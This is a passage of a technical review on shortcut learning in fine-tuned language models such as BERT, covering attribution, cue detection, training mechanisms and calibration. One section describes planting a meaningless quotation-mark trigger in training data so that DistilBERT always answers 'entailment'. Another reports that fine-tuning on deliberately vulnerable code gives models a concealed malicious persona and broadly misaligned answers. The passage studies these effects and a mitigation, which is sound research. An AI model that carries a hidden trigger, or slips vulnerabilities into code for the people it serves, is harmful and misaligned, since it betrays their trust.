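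1. Choose a baseline input that carries no information. Du and colleagues used zeros for every word.
2. Move from the baseline to the real input in m equal steps. They used 50.
3. At each step, compute the gradient of the probability of the correct label with respect to every number that represents a word.
4. Average the gradients over the steps and multiply by the distance from the baseline to the real input.
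5. Combine the results for each word into one score, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

For an input x, a baseline x₀ and an output probability f, steps 2 to 4 amount to

attribution = (x − x₀) · (1/m) · Σ ∂f(x₀ + (k/m)(x − x₀))/∂x, summed over k = 1 to m

An invented example shows why the method needs the intermediate steps. Suppose a model with two labels represents the word "not" by a number x, which is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, and computes the probability of contradiction as 1/(1 + exp(3 − 10x)). The probability is 4.7% without the word and 99.9% with it. Yet the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.009, because a probability so close to 100% can hardly rise further. With enough steps, the average gradient along the path from 0 to 1 is 0.95, which is the difference between the two probabilities.

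Du and colleagues checked whether the most influential words in each training example were in the top 5% of the LMI ranking, where function words and punctuation are common. The single most influential word was in the top 5% in 25.3% of MNLI examples. At least one of the two most influential words was there in 51.3% of examples, and at least one of the three most influential in 66.0%. On FEVER, the figure for the three most influential words was 31.4%. Du and colleagues conclude that the models rely too heavily on words with high LMI.

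These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would give, and Du and colleagues report no such baseline. If a fraction q of the words in a text belongs to the head, three words picked at random will include at least one head word with probability

1 − (1 − q)³

If about 30% of the words in a text are head words, three random words would include at least one head word 66% of the time. Two random words would include one 51% of the time, which matches what Du and colleagues found, and a single random word would be a head word 30% of the time, which is more than they found. Words like "the" and "is", together with punctuation, could easily make up 30% of a text, so the reported 66.0% is compatible with BERT having no preference for head words.

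More convincingly, they also found that the most influential word was in the hypothesis, rather than the premise, in 75.8% of entailed MNLI pairs, 94.6% of contradictions and 96.3% of neutral pairs. Hypotheses are usually shorter than premises, so a randomly chosen word would be in the hypothesis less than half the time. One would expect this imbalance from a model that uses the annotation artifacts in the hypotheses.

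Even this evidence is indirect, because Du and colleagues applied the method to the output of BERT's encoder, where the vector at each word's position already contains information from the rest of the text. A high score at a word in the hypothesis may therefore reflect a comparison with the premise. Du and colleagues also added an extra network on top of BERT for the classification, which they think may have increased the reliance on shortcuts.

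The choice of attribution method also matters. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tested how well four popular attribution methods reveal shortcuts based on single words. Some configurations of these methods that earlier work had dismissed did better than the ones that work had recommended. A researcher who doesn't already know the shortcut can't easily tell which configuration to trust.

Even a correct attribution doesn't show whether a model relies on a shortcut. If "not" is the most influential word in "The man is not playing an instrument", the model may be using it as a shortcut, or it may have understood the sentence. Attribution is useful for choosing which cues to test by other means.

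### Planting a cue

When researchers put a cue into the training data themselves, they know exactly what it is and that it has nothing to do with the task. Du and colleagues added an unusual double quotation mark to the start of the hypothesis in 10% of MNLI's entailment training examples, roughly 13,000 pairs, and left all other training examples unchanged. They then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on this data and tested it on a difficult subset of MNLI with the mark added to every hypothesis.

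The model answered "entailment" every time, so its accuracy was 100% on entailed pairs and 0% on contradictions and neutral pairs. Difficulty can't explain the errors, because DistilBERT trained on the ordinary data got 73% of the same subset right without the mark. The regular MNLI test pairs, which don't contain the mark, would not have revealed the problem, because the model with the planted cue scored 82.0% on them, compared with 82.4% for the ordinary one.

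Du and colleagues also show how the mark changed individual answers. For the premise "Equivalent to increasing national saving to 19" and the hypothesis "National savings are 18 now", the model answered "contradiction" with a probability of 53%. With the mark added, it answered "entailment" with a probability that rounds to 100%. For another pair, it answered "contradiction" with near certainty without the mark and "entailment" with a probability of 97% with it. These are selected examples, so they don't show how large the effect on confidence is in general.

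The experiment convincingly shows that a fine-tuned model can let a meaningless cue override everything else, but the cue was unrealistically reliable. Every marked training example was an entailment, so following the mark always gave the right label in training. Natural cues are less reliable. In the MNLI sample that Ravuru and Srivastava examined, only 53% of the examples with a negation word in the hypothesis were contradictions. A model that blindly follows a perfect cue may well still weigh a moderately reliable one against the rest of the text.

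### Editing natural cues out of a text

Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK to find out whether a model uses the cues already in its training data. This largely automatic procedure finds candidate cues and then removes them from individual texts.

The removal step is necessary because a model may not use a correlated word such as "never" if another feature works just as well. For example, a model might classify NLI pairs only by how many words the two sentences share, predicting "contradiction" when they share few. If hypotheses containing "never" also tend to share few words with their premises, this model will predict "contradiction" more often when "never" is present, even though it doesn't use the word. Removing "never" while keeping the overlap the same won't change its prediction.

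For MNLI, the procedure had these steps:

1. Propose cues. GPT-4o received small batches from a sample of 5,000 training examples, without labels, and suggested surface patterns. It wrote each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. This produced 625 candidates.
2. Remove faulty and duplicate candidates. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the code matched the description. After this step, 172 candidates remained.
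3. Test for correlation. A candidate had to be significantly associated with a label in one part of the sample and again in a part held back for this purpose. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten with the best combined scores for strength, frequency and reliability.
4. Look for signs of reliance. Among examples where the cue points to the wrong label, they checked whether the model chose that label more often than it did when the cue was absent. All ten cues passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.
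5. Edit the texts. GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. The code from step 1 checked that the cue was gone, and Qwen3-32B labelled the new pair without being told the intended label.
6. Measure the effect. They compared the model's probability for the cue's label before and after the edit. To count as confirmed, a cue had to produce a statistically significant drop of more than 3 percentage points on average.

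The table lists the ten cues. The odds ratio is how many times higher the odds of the label are when the cue is present, and the drop is the average for BERT, in percentage points.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Drop | Confirmed on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | Both |
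| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one of the sentences | Contradiction | 5.58 | 8.6 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | BERT |
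| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

UNMASK confirmed nine cues on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same results for all three random seeds. The nine cues on BERT amount to fewer separate shortcuts, because three are versions of word overlap, five involve negation or absolute words, and one is length. UNMASK uses no list of known cues, so it is reassuring that it found word overlap and negation, which HANS and the studies of annotation artifacts had already pointed to.

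The evidence is too weak to show that neither model uses the last cue in the table, although Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as an example of a strong correlation that neither uses. The cue is rare, so they had only 27 edited examples to test it on, compared with 421 for negation words. The average drop was 7.4 points, about as large as the drop for negation words. They calculated that the test had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

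The odds of contradiction are more than five times as high when the cue with "there" and "no" is present, but removing the cue from 78 examples had no detectable effect on RoBERTa (p = 0.91). The same edits lowered BERT's probabilities. For the other two cues that only BERT failed on, RoBERTa's results were less clear, with p-values of 0.10 and 0.17.

### What an edit changes besides the cue

When an example contains several cues, UNMASK removes them together by default. In one example it edited, the premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and that all the shikara towers are Hindu and all the white stupas Buddhist. The hypothesis is that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" may take this form, because "no one" knows how to build in that style. GPT-4o deleted both instances of "all" from the premise and changed the hypothesis to say that the temples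 "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown".

This edit removed four of the ten cues at once, so if BERT's probability for contradiction then falls, we can't tell which of the four was responsible. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge this and treat each measured drop as an upper limit on what the individual cue contributes. (Strictly, that holds only if the cues removed together all push the model in the same direction.) The totals of nine and six therefore count cues whose removal, often along with others, changed the model's probabilities.

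The problem is larger for the toxicity dataset CivilComments, where UNMASK confirmed all ten candidate cues on both models. Removing religious keywords lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points. But insults such as "idiot" were also on the list of cues, and an edit that removed a religious keyword from an abusive comment would normally have removed the insult too. In a stricter version of the test, each edit removed one cue and kept the others. Nine of the ten cues still passed on BERT, so the model does seem to rely on religious and ethnic terms, even if the 43-point drop overstates how much.

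Another flaw in the temple example is that the new hypothesis still contains a negation, "cannot". The code counted the cue as removed because its list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot". Edits like this would make a model's reliance on negation look smaller than it is.

Other flaws work in the opposite direction. A human reviewer checked 50 of the NLI edits and found that 45 clearly kept the correct label. In the other five, the meaning had shifted slightly, for example from "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten changed the correct label, a perfect model's average probability for the old label would fall by about 10 points, more than the drop for four of the nine confirmed cues. Changed labels are probably not the main explanation for BERT's results. RoBERTa is more accurate and was given the same edits, so it should have reacted at least as strongly to a changed label,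 but its probabilities barely moved for three cues.

RoBERTa reacted to the overlap cues as BERT did, so comparing the two models does not give the same reassurance here. Reducing the overlap in an entailed pair means paraphrasing one of the sentences, which makes the entailment harder to recognise, so even a model without any shortcut might become less certain. HANS avoids this problem because it keeps the overlap complete and changes the grammar. The two tests have different weaknesses but give the same result for BERT, which makes the case for an overlap shortcut considerably stronger than either test would alone.

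### Sentiment words

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied UNMASK to BERT models trained on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. The candidate shortcuts were groups of words such as "superb" and "excellent", with average odds ratios of about 5. Five groups on SST-2 and eight on IMDB occurred often enough to test, and UNMASK confirmed none of them. Removing the words changed the model's probability by an average of 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 points on IMDB. They used only BERT and one random seed in this experiment.

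They regard this as the correct result because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. It is also a check on the NLI results, since it shows that GPT-4o's rewriting doesn't by itself lower a model's probabilities by several points.

But sentiment models could still rely on shortcuts despite this result. Each edit had to preserve the review's sentiment, so the new text must have expressed the same opinion in some other way, and an IMDB review of more than 200 words usually contains plenty of other evidence. The experiment shows that BERT can classify a favourable review correctly without the word "superb", but not whether the word would make BERT classify an unfavourable review as positive.

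## Why does fine-tuning favour the easy pattern?

BERT had better information available than word overlap. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that recovered who does what to whom from BERT's representations with more than 90% accuracy. Yet fine-tuned BERT mostly matched words, even though some MNLI pairs contradict that rule. Researchers have proposed several largely compatible mechanisms to explain this, but much of the evidence for them comes from toy models.

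### Cues come first

Du and colleagues tried to measure what BERT learns first. They scored each MNLI training example by whether one of its two most influential words ranked in the top 5% by local mutual information, and by how closely its word attributions after the first epoch (one pass through the training data) resembled those at the end of training. They then split the examples into a shortcut half and a hard half, and trained BERT on the shortcut half first. Validation loss fell and accuracy rose during the shortcut half, but both trends reversed when BERT moved on to the hard half.

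Du and colleagues infer that BERT also learns the shortcut examples first in ordinary training, where the order is random, but their experiment is weak evidence for this. The score is higher for examples that BERT handles the same way early and late in training, so the shortcut half contains early-learned examples partly by construction. Their general settings also froze BERT's pretrained layers during the first epoch. Unless they changed this for the experiment, the curves only show how fast the new layers on top learn from BERT's existing representations.

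Better evidence comes from Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and tracked the minority examples, which contradict the cue. In this study, these were non-entailment pairs in which at least 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. The training loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero, longer than the average loss took. On held-out data, average accuracy stopped rising around epoch 5, while accuracy on the minority examples rose until about epoch 10. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, also report that the examples a model learns and then forgets, or never learns, tend to be minority examples.

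Du and colleagues attribute the order to simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to pick up the simplest features that reduce the loss. Shah and colleagues gave this idea some theoretical support in 2020 by proving that neural networks in a simplified setting learn a linear function before a non-linear one in the first epoch, according to *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Puli and colleagues object that this only describes the start of training and doesn't explain why the model fails to learn the better feature later.

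Gradient starvation, which Pezeshki and colleagues described in 2021, is one possible answer. Once a model has learned one feature, the loss on most examples is small, and little gradient remains to teach it the others. A short calculation shows how strong the effect can be. With two labels, the push that an example gives to the model's scores is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. Suppose the cue matches the label in 90% of examples and the intended feature matches it in all of them. At the start, p is 0.5 everywhere, so the average push towards the intended feature is 0.5. A model that uses only the cue reaches its lowest loss when it gives the cue's label a probability of 90%. The average push is then

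0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

or about a third of its original strength. With a cue that is right 99% of the time, it falls to about 4% of its original strength, and with a perfect cue it approaches zero.

In this calculation, the push toward the intended feature is weakened but not eliminated, so a model would eventually learn the feature if training continued long enough. Pezeshki and colleagues showed that a model can end up depending more on an imperfect feature than on a perfect one, but Puli and colleagues note that the proof covers a special setting, whose main assumption fails even in a simple linear example. Gradient starvation would explain why language models progress slowly on minority examples in MNLI. But progress would also be slow if those pairs are simply harder, which they probably are, since their labels often depend on small differences in grammar.

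### Availability against predictiveness

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They generated data from two features, a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that matched it no more often than that. They mixed both into an input of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution.

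A classifier can be right to make some use of a less predictive feature, because it may add information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the best possible classifier. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied too much on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied mainly on it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias. Linear models had almost none, but adding a single non-linear layer produced it.

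These experiments used images and vectors of numbers, where researchers can make a feature more available by enlarging it. They can't enlarge a feature of a sentence in this way, so for language models they have to measure availability. Lovering and colleagues measured it, which they called extractability, by training a classifier to detect the feature and computing how many bits it takes to transmit the correct answers with the classifier's help. A feature that the classifier learns quickly takes few bits.

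They first trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of the number 2 as the cue. They varied the number of counterexamples, which contained the cue but not the intended feature, so that following the cue gave the wrong label. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect as the cue, the network made no errors once counterexamples were 0.1% of the training data. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers were equal, which took over a thousand times as many bits to transmit, the network still made errors when counterexamples were a large part of the data.

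Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 datasets that each paired a grammatical rule with a cue. In one, the rule was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the cue was a singular noun before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" follows the rule and contains the cue. Changing "wound" to "wounds" breaks the rule but keeps the cue.

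For each dataset, they looked for the smallest share of counterexamples with which the model became nearly perfect. The easier the rule was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). When the rule was easier to extract than the cue, models learned it even from data with no counterexamples, where the cue always appeared alongside the rule.

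This is the most direct evidence that availability matters in language models, though Lovering and colleagues say they haven't shown that it is a cause. The two quantities they correlate also overlap. To measure how extractable a grammatical rule was, they trained a classifier to separate sentences with both rule and cue from sentences with the cue alone, and a model has to learn the same distinction from the counterexamples. But the overlap can't explain the whole result. For BERT, the rule's difficulty alone had a correlation of only 0.44 with the share of counterexamples needed, and its difficulty relative to the cue was a much better predictor. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to reinforcement learning.

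### Large margins

Puli and colleagues ask why training would settle on a shortcut when another feature predicts every label perfectly. They study a linear model, which computes a score f(x) = w · x from the inputs x and the weights w and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the score. The margin of an example with label y is y · f(x). It is positive if the answer is right, and it grows as the score moves further to the correct side of zero. The loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)).

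This loss falls as the margin grows, but it never reaches zero. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further. The weights keep growing, but their direction settles. The examples with the smallest margins come to account for most of the loss, so training moves towards the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given length of the weight vector. The shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1 points in the same direction.

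In Puli and colleagues' data, each example consists of 300 numbers:

- The cue has a size of 10, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time.
- The intended feature has a size of 1, and its sign always matches the label.
- The other 298 numbers are random noise.

After training on 1,000 examples, the model got all of them right but scored less than 40% on test data in which the cue matched the label only 10% of the time. It was right on about 90% of new examples where the cue matched the label and about 30% of those where it didn't.

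A smaller, invented case shows why a preference for large margins can lead there. The cue and the intended feature stay the same, but five training examples contradict the cue. Each of the five also has a unique quirk, such as a rare name, that adds an input of size 10.

| What the weights use | Margin, ordinary examples | Margin, the five exceptions | Margin, new exceptions | Length of weights |
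| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended feature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Cue | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.10 |
| Cue and the five quirks | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.46 |
| Best mixture of all three | 1 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.42 |

The cue is large, so a weight of 0.1 on it gives the ordinary examples a margin of 1. It also gives the five exceptions a margin of −1, and a weight of 0.2 on each one's quirk raises that to 1. The total length is √(0.1² + 5 × 0.2²), or 0.46, less than half the length needed to use the intended feature alone. The shortest possible solution gets 83% of the margin on ordinary examples from the cue and 17% from the intended feature. It classifies the training data perfectly but gets new exceptions wrong, because their quirks did not appear in training.

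The model learns nothing about the intended feature from the exceptions in this example, because it memorises them. The number of exceptions still matters, since each additional quirk makes the weight vector longer. With 25 or more exceptions, the best mixture gives the intended feature more influence than the cue. The number of ordinary examples makes no difference.

In Puli and colleagues' own data, all examples share the same 298 noise inputs, so weights that fit the exceptions also disturb the ordinary examples. As the number of noise inputs d grows, the benefit to the exceptions grows in proportion to d, but the disturbance grows only in proportion to √d. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin solution relies more on the cue than on the intended feature if the cue is large enough and the exceptions are few enough relative to d. The theorem holds even for models with fewer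 parameters than training examples. But they prove only that suitable constants exist, so the theorem may not apply to an experiment with about 100 exceptions and 298 noise inputs.

The noise also explains an apparent conflict with Hermann and colleagues, who found hardly any bias in linear models. Their inputs contained only the two features, so a linear model had no quirks it could use to fit the exceptions, whereas real text has many.

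For language models, the evidence is indirect. Puli and colleagues designed loss functions that discourage very large or unequal margins and tested them on the toxicity dataset CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and identity group where the model does worst, rose from 60.1% under standard training to between 67.8% and 69.9%. This fits the theory, but each figure is an average of only two runs. The theory also assumes that some feature predicts every label perfectly, which is probably not true of CivilComments because people disagree about what is toxic. Tu and colleagues report that three or four epochs of fine-tuning are typically enough for good in-distribution accuracy, so fine-tuning may stop well before the model reaches the maximum margin, which training approaches slowly.

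### What a few exceptions can teach

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI for 20 epochs. Its accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three, but its accuracy on HANS, the challenge set for overlap shortcuts, kept rising until about the tenth. If BERT had merely memorised the exceptions in MNLI, the extra fine-tuning should not have made it much better at new ones. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretrained models can generalise from the minority examples, and that this is why pretraining makes them more robust.

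They compared models with different amounts of pretraining on two tasks. The second task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Its training data, QQP, come from the website Quora, and its challenge set, PAWS, contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over five runs.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
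| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT, large version | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa, large version | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Tu and colleagues counted 727 non-entailment pairs in MNLI in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably because they matched words differently.) To test whether such pairs account for the improvement on HANS, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the highest overlap. With 6.4% of the data removed, most pretrained models did little better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect.

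This is strong evidence that the models learn from training examples that contradict the cue. It doesn't show that the 727 pairs alone are responsible, since 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, most of which had only partial overlap. Tu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a few hundred pairs in an experiment on QQP. They trained a BERT model on QQP and other datasets, then repeated the training without 228 QQP pairs (less than 0.1% of QQP) that used the same words but differed in meaning. Accuracy on PAWS fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when they removed 228 random pairs instead.

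The results in the PAWS column fit this explanation less well, because pretraining hardly helped there even though QQP also contains exceptions. Tu and colleagues suggest that exceptions like those in PAWS are harder to learn from. When they trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are more than twice as long on average. The type of exception also matters. Of the 727 pairs in MNLI, 85% contradict only the general overlap rule, and few resemble the subsequence and constituent cases in HANS. This would help explain why RoBERTa did so much better on lexical overlap than on the other two shortcuts.

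Lovering and colleagues' results suggest why pretraining helps a model learn from a handful of exceptions. A network that already represents subjects and objects only has to connect them to the label, while an untrained network would first have to learn to represent them from the same few sentences. Tu and colleagues leave open why pretrained models don't memorise the exceptions, as the linear model does.

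### Patterns that surprise the pretrained model

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account, for models that generate text. Its main example is a dataset of insecure code, whose makers asked a language model for hidden and subtle vulnerabilities. Each sample demonstrates the task of writing vulnerable code and also carries the persona of someone who conceals malicious intent. Models fine-tuned on this data give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat the persona as a shortcut that the models learned along with the task.

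They split the loss on an example into two parts: −log p(T) for the task T, and −log p(S | T) for the unintended property S given that task. A pretrained model can already code to some extent, so the first part is moderate. But a coding task doesn't suggest a malicious author, so p(S | T) is low, and the second part and its gradient are large. They summarise this as "spurious means surprising".

Their theorem concerns LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that adds a low-rank matrix to each of the model's weight matrices. It assumes that the gradient of each example is the sum of a part for S and a part for T, and that three conditions hold:

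1. The part for S has the same direction in every example and varies only in size.
2. The part for T is spread fairly evenly over many directions, because the task has many subtopics.
3. The part for S is, on average, much larger than the average part for T.

Under these conditions, the strongest direction in the total update (its top singular vectors) is close to the direction of S. If A is the average size of the part for S, M the size of the average part for T, and r the number of directions over which the task is spread, the alignment between the two directions is at least

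1 − 2M / (A√r)

minus an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. A value of 1 means a perfect match. With A five times M and r = 16, the alignment is at least 0.9 before that error. With A only half of M, the bound is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

The experiments support the idea that one direction carries much of the unwanted behaviour. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked updates along the strongest direction in a 32-billion-parameter coding model, the share of misaligned answers fell from 59.1% to zero. The model still produced vulnerable code, as the task required, in 92.3% of cases, down from 93.9%. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a smaller model on financial posts from Reddit, most of them right-leaning. This raised the probability of right-leaning answers on other political topics from 33.6% to 47.3%, but only to 39.7% when they blocked the strongest direction.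 That direction accounted for 63% of the variance in the unblocked update in this experiment, and 60% in a third experiment on bad medical advice.

None of this shows that surprise is the reason. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues don't directly compare the sizes of the gradients for S and T, and a dominant direction could come from anything that all the examples share. They cite an earlier comparison in which the same insecure code, presented as teaching material, did not lead to broad misalignment. This shows that framing matters, as their theory predicts, but other explanations of the persona's effect predict it too.

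It is also doubtful whether the account applies to a classifier like BERT. A model that generates text has to produce the persona, so the persona contributes to the loss. In NLI, the cue is part of the input and the model predicts only the label, so the loss has no separate term for the cue. The link between "not" and contradiction also wouldn't be especially surprising, because BERT's output layer starts from random weights and has to learn every link between text and label from scratch.

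## Why are shortcut answers so confident, and what does calibration miss?

Standard training rewards confidence. Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss. For a single example, this loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The loss falls whenever p rises, even if the model's answer was already right.

With two labels, the softmax formula turns the gap between the two scores into a confidence:

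confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

The table shows how the loss on one example changes as the gap widens, depending on whether the model's answer is right or wrong.

| Gap | Confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.007 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 10.00005 |

Widening the gap from 2 to 5 doesn't change the answer, so it does nothing for accuracy, but it cuts the loss on a correct answer by about 95%. The incentive that kept the weights growing in the margin argument therefore also pushes probabilities towards certainty. As *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* points out, this continues even after the model stops making errors on its training data.

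### What holds confidence back

As the last column of the table shows, a very confident wrong answer incurs a high loss, so examples that contradict a cue should keep a model from becoming too confident in it.

Suppose a cue matches the label in 90% of training examples and the model uses nothing else. At a gap of 5, its average loss is 0.9 × 0.007 + 0.1 × 5.007, or 0.507. At a gap of 2, it is 0.327. The lowest possible average, 0.325, comes at a gap of about 2.2, where the confidence is exactly 90%. This example follows from a general result cited in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, that expected cross-entropy is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses similar reasoning to predict that language models trained with cross-entropy will be calibrated on in-distribution data under certain conditions, but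 it makes no such prediction for reinforcement learning.

So cross-entropy seems to encourage calibrated probabilities when minimised over all possible examples, but ever-higher confidence when minimised on a finite training set. A large network can memorise the exceptions in its training set, much as the linear model in the margin argument used the quirks of its five exceptions. After that, high confidence no longer increases the loss on any training example, and every further increase in confidence lowers the training loss. On new text, the cue is still wrong one time in ten, so the model may give 99% confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time.

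*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* shows this happening in an image classifier. Late in training, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its loss rose because its probabilities were getting worse. A larger model makes this easier, but size isn't the only cause. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) found that plain logistic regression was also overconfident in a simulation.

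None of this is specific to shortcuts, but shortcuts make it worse. A model that uses only the cue gives exceptions the same scores as ordinary examples, and so the same confidence, because the cue appears in both. A model that also uses other words may be slightly less confident when those words support a different answer.

Du and colleagues, in the study where they planted a quotation mark in MNLI, attribute overconfidence to models associating shortcut words too strongly with certain labels. Their three MNLI examples don't clearly show this. BERT gave two of its answers a probability that rounds to 100%, but gave only 67% to the one they identify as a shortcut error. Three selected examples are little evidence either way, and measuring the effect requires a statistic over many predictions.

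### A shortcut can be perfectly calibrated

A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise for every other level of confidence. The most common measure of how far a model departs from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers:

1. sort the predictions into M bins by confidence, for example ten bins from 0–10% to 90–100%;
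2. compute the accuracy and the average confidence in each bin;
3. average the gaps between the two, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its number of predictions.

As a formula, with n predictions in total and n_m of them in bin m,

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|, summed over m = 1 to M

If a model uses only the cue and always follows it with 90% confidence, all its predictions fall into one bin. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is then the gap between 0.90 and its accuracy, which is the share of examples where the cue matches the label.

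| Test data | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence in wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cue matches the label in 90% of examples, as in training | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| Cue matches in 50% | 50% | 0.40 | 90% |
| Cue matches in 10% | 10% | 0.80 | 90% |
| Counterexamples only | 0% | 0.90 | 90% |

The model is identical in all four rows. Calibration depends on both the model and the data distribution, so a model can only be called calibrated with respect to particular data. An ECE of 0 on the usual held-out test set means that the cue was as reliable there as the model's confidence implied, but users can't infer from it whether the cue has anything to do with the task or how reliable it will be elsewhere.

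No fixed confidence would make this model calibrated on the data in both the first and second rows, since one requires 90% and the other 50%. Calibration on several distributions is therefore much harder to achieve than calibration on one. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* that, under certain conditions, a model calibrated on several distributions is free of spurious correlations. But the distributions have to differ in how often the cue matches the label. If it matched in 90% of examples in every distribution, the model could be calibrated on all of them and still use the cue.

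### Errors that average out

The first row of the table has a second problem, which occurs even when the data doesn't change. Out of 1,000 in-distribution answers, 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and the model is 90% confident in each. Its average confidence matches its accuracy, but its confidence is too low for the 900 right answers and far too high for the 100 wrong ones.

In a medical example from *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022), a calibrated classifier assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer, and 60% of them have it. But the group could consist of one subgroup in which everybody has cancer and another in which only 20% do. Grouping loss is the part of a model's error that comes from such differences among examples with the same confidence.

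The Brier score makes the point exact. For each prediction, it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the outcome, counting the correct label as 1 and the others as 0. With two labels, a right answer at 90% confidence costs 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and a wrong one costs 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. The average for the cue-following model on in-distribution data is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18

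This score splits into a calibration loss, a grouping loss and an irreducible part that comes from labels the text doesn't fully determine. The calibration loss here is zero. If every text has one clearly correct label, the irreducible part is also zero, so the whole 0.18 is grouping loss. A model that read the text properly could reduce it to zero.

The Brier score alone can't establish this, because labels on which people genuinely disagree could also produce 0.18. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss by dividing examples with similar confidence into regions and comparing how often the label is correct in each. They found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language models, notably when the test data came from a different distribution.

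Real models usually combine a cue with other evidence, and this can also lead to confident errors. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, argue that standard training calibrates a model separately for examples with and without the cue, each to its own label rate in the training data. Suppose that 90% of training hypotheses containing "not" are contradictions, and that there are only two labels. In one sentence pair, the rest of the text favours the other label by three to one. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the label, the odds of contradiction are

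9/1 × 1/3 = 3/1

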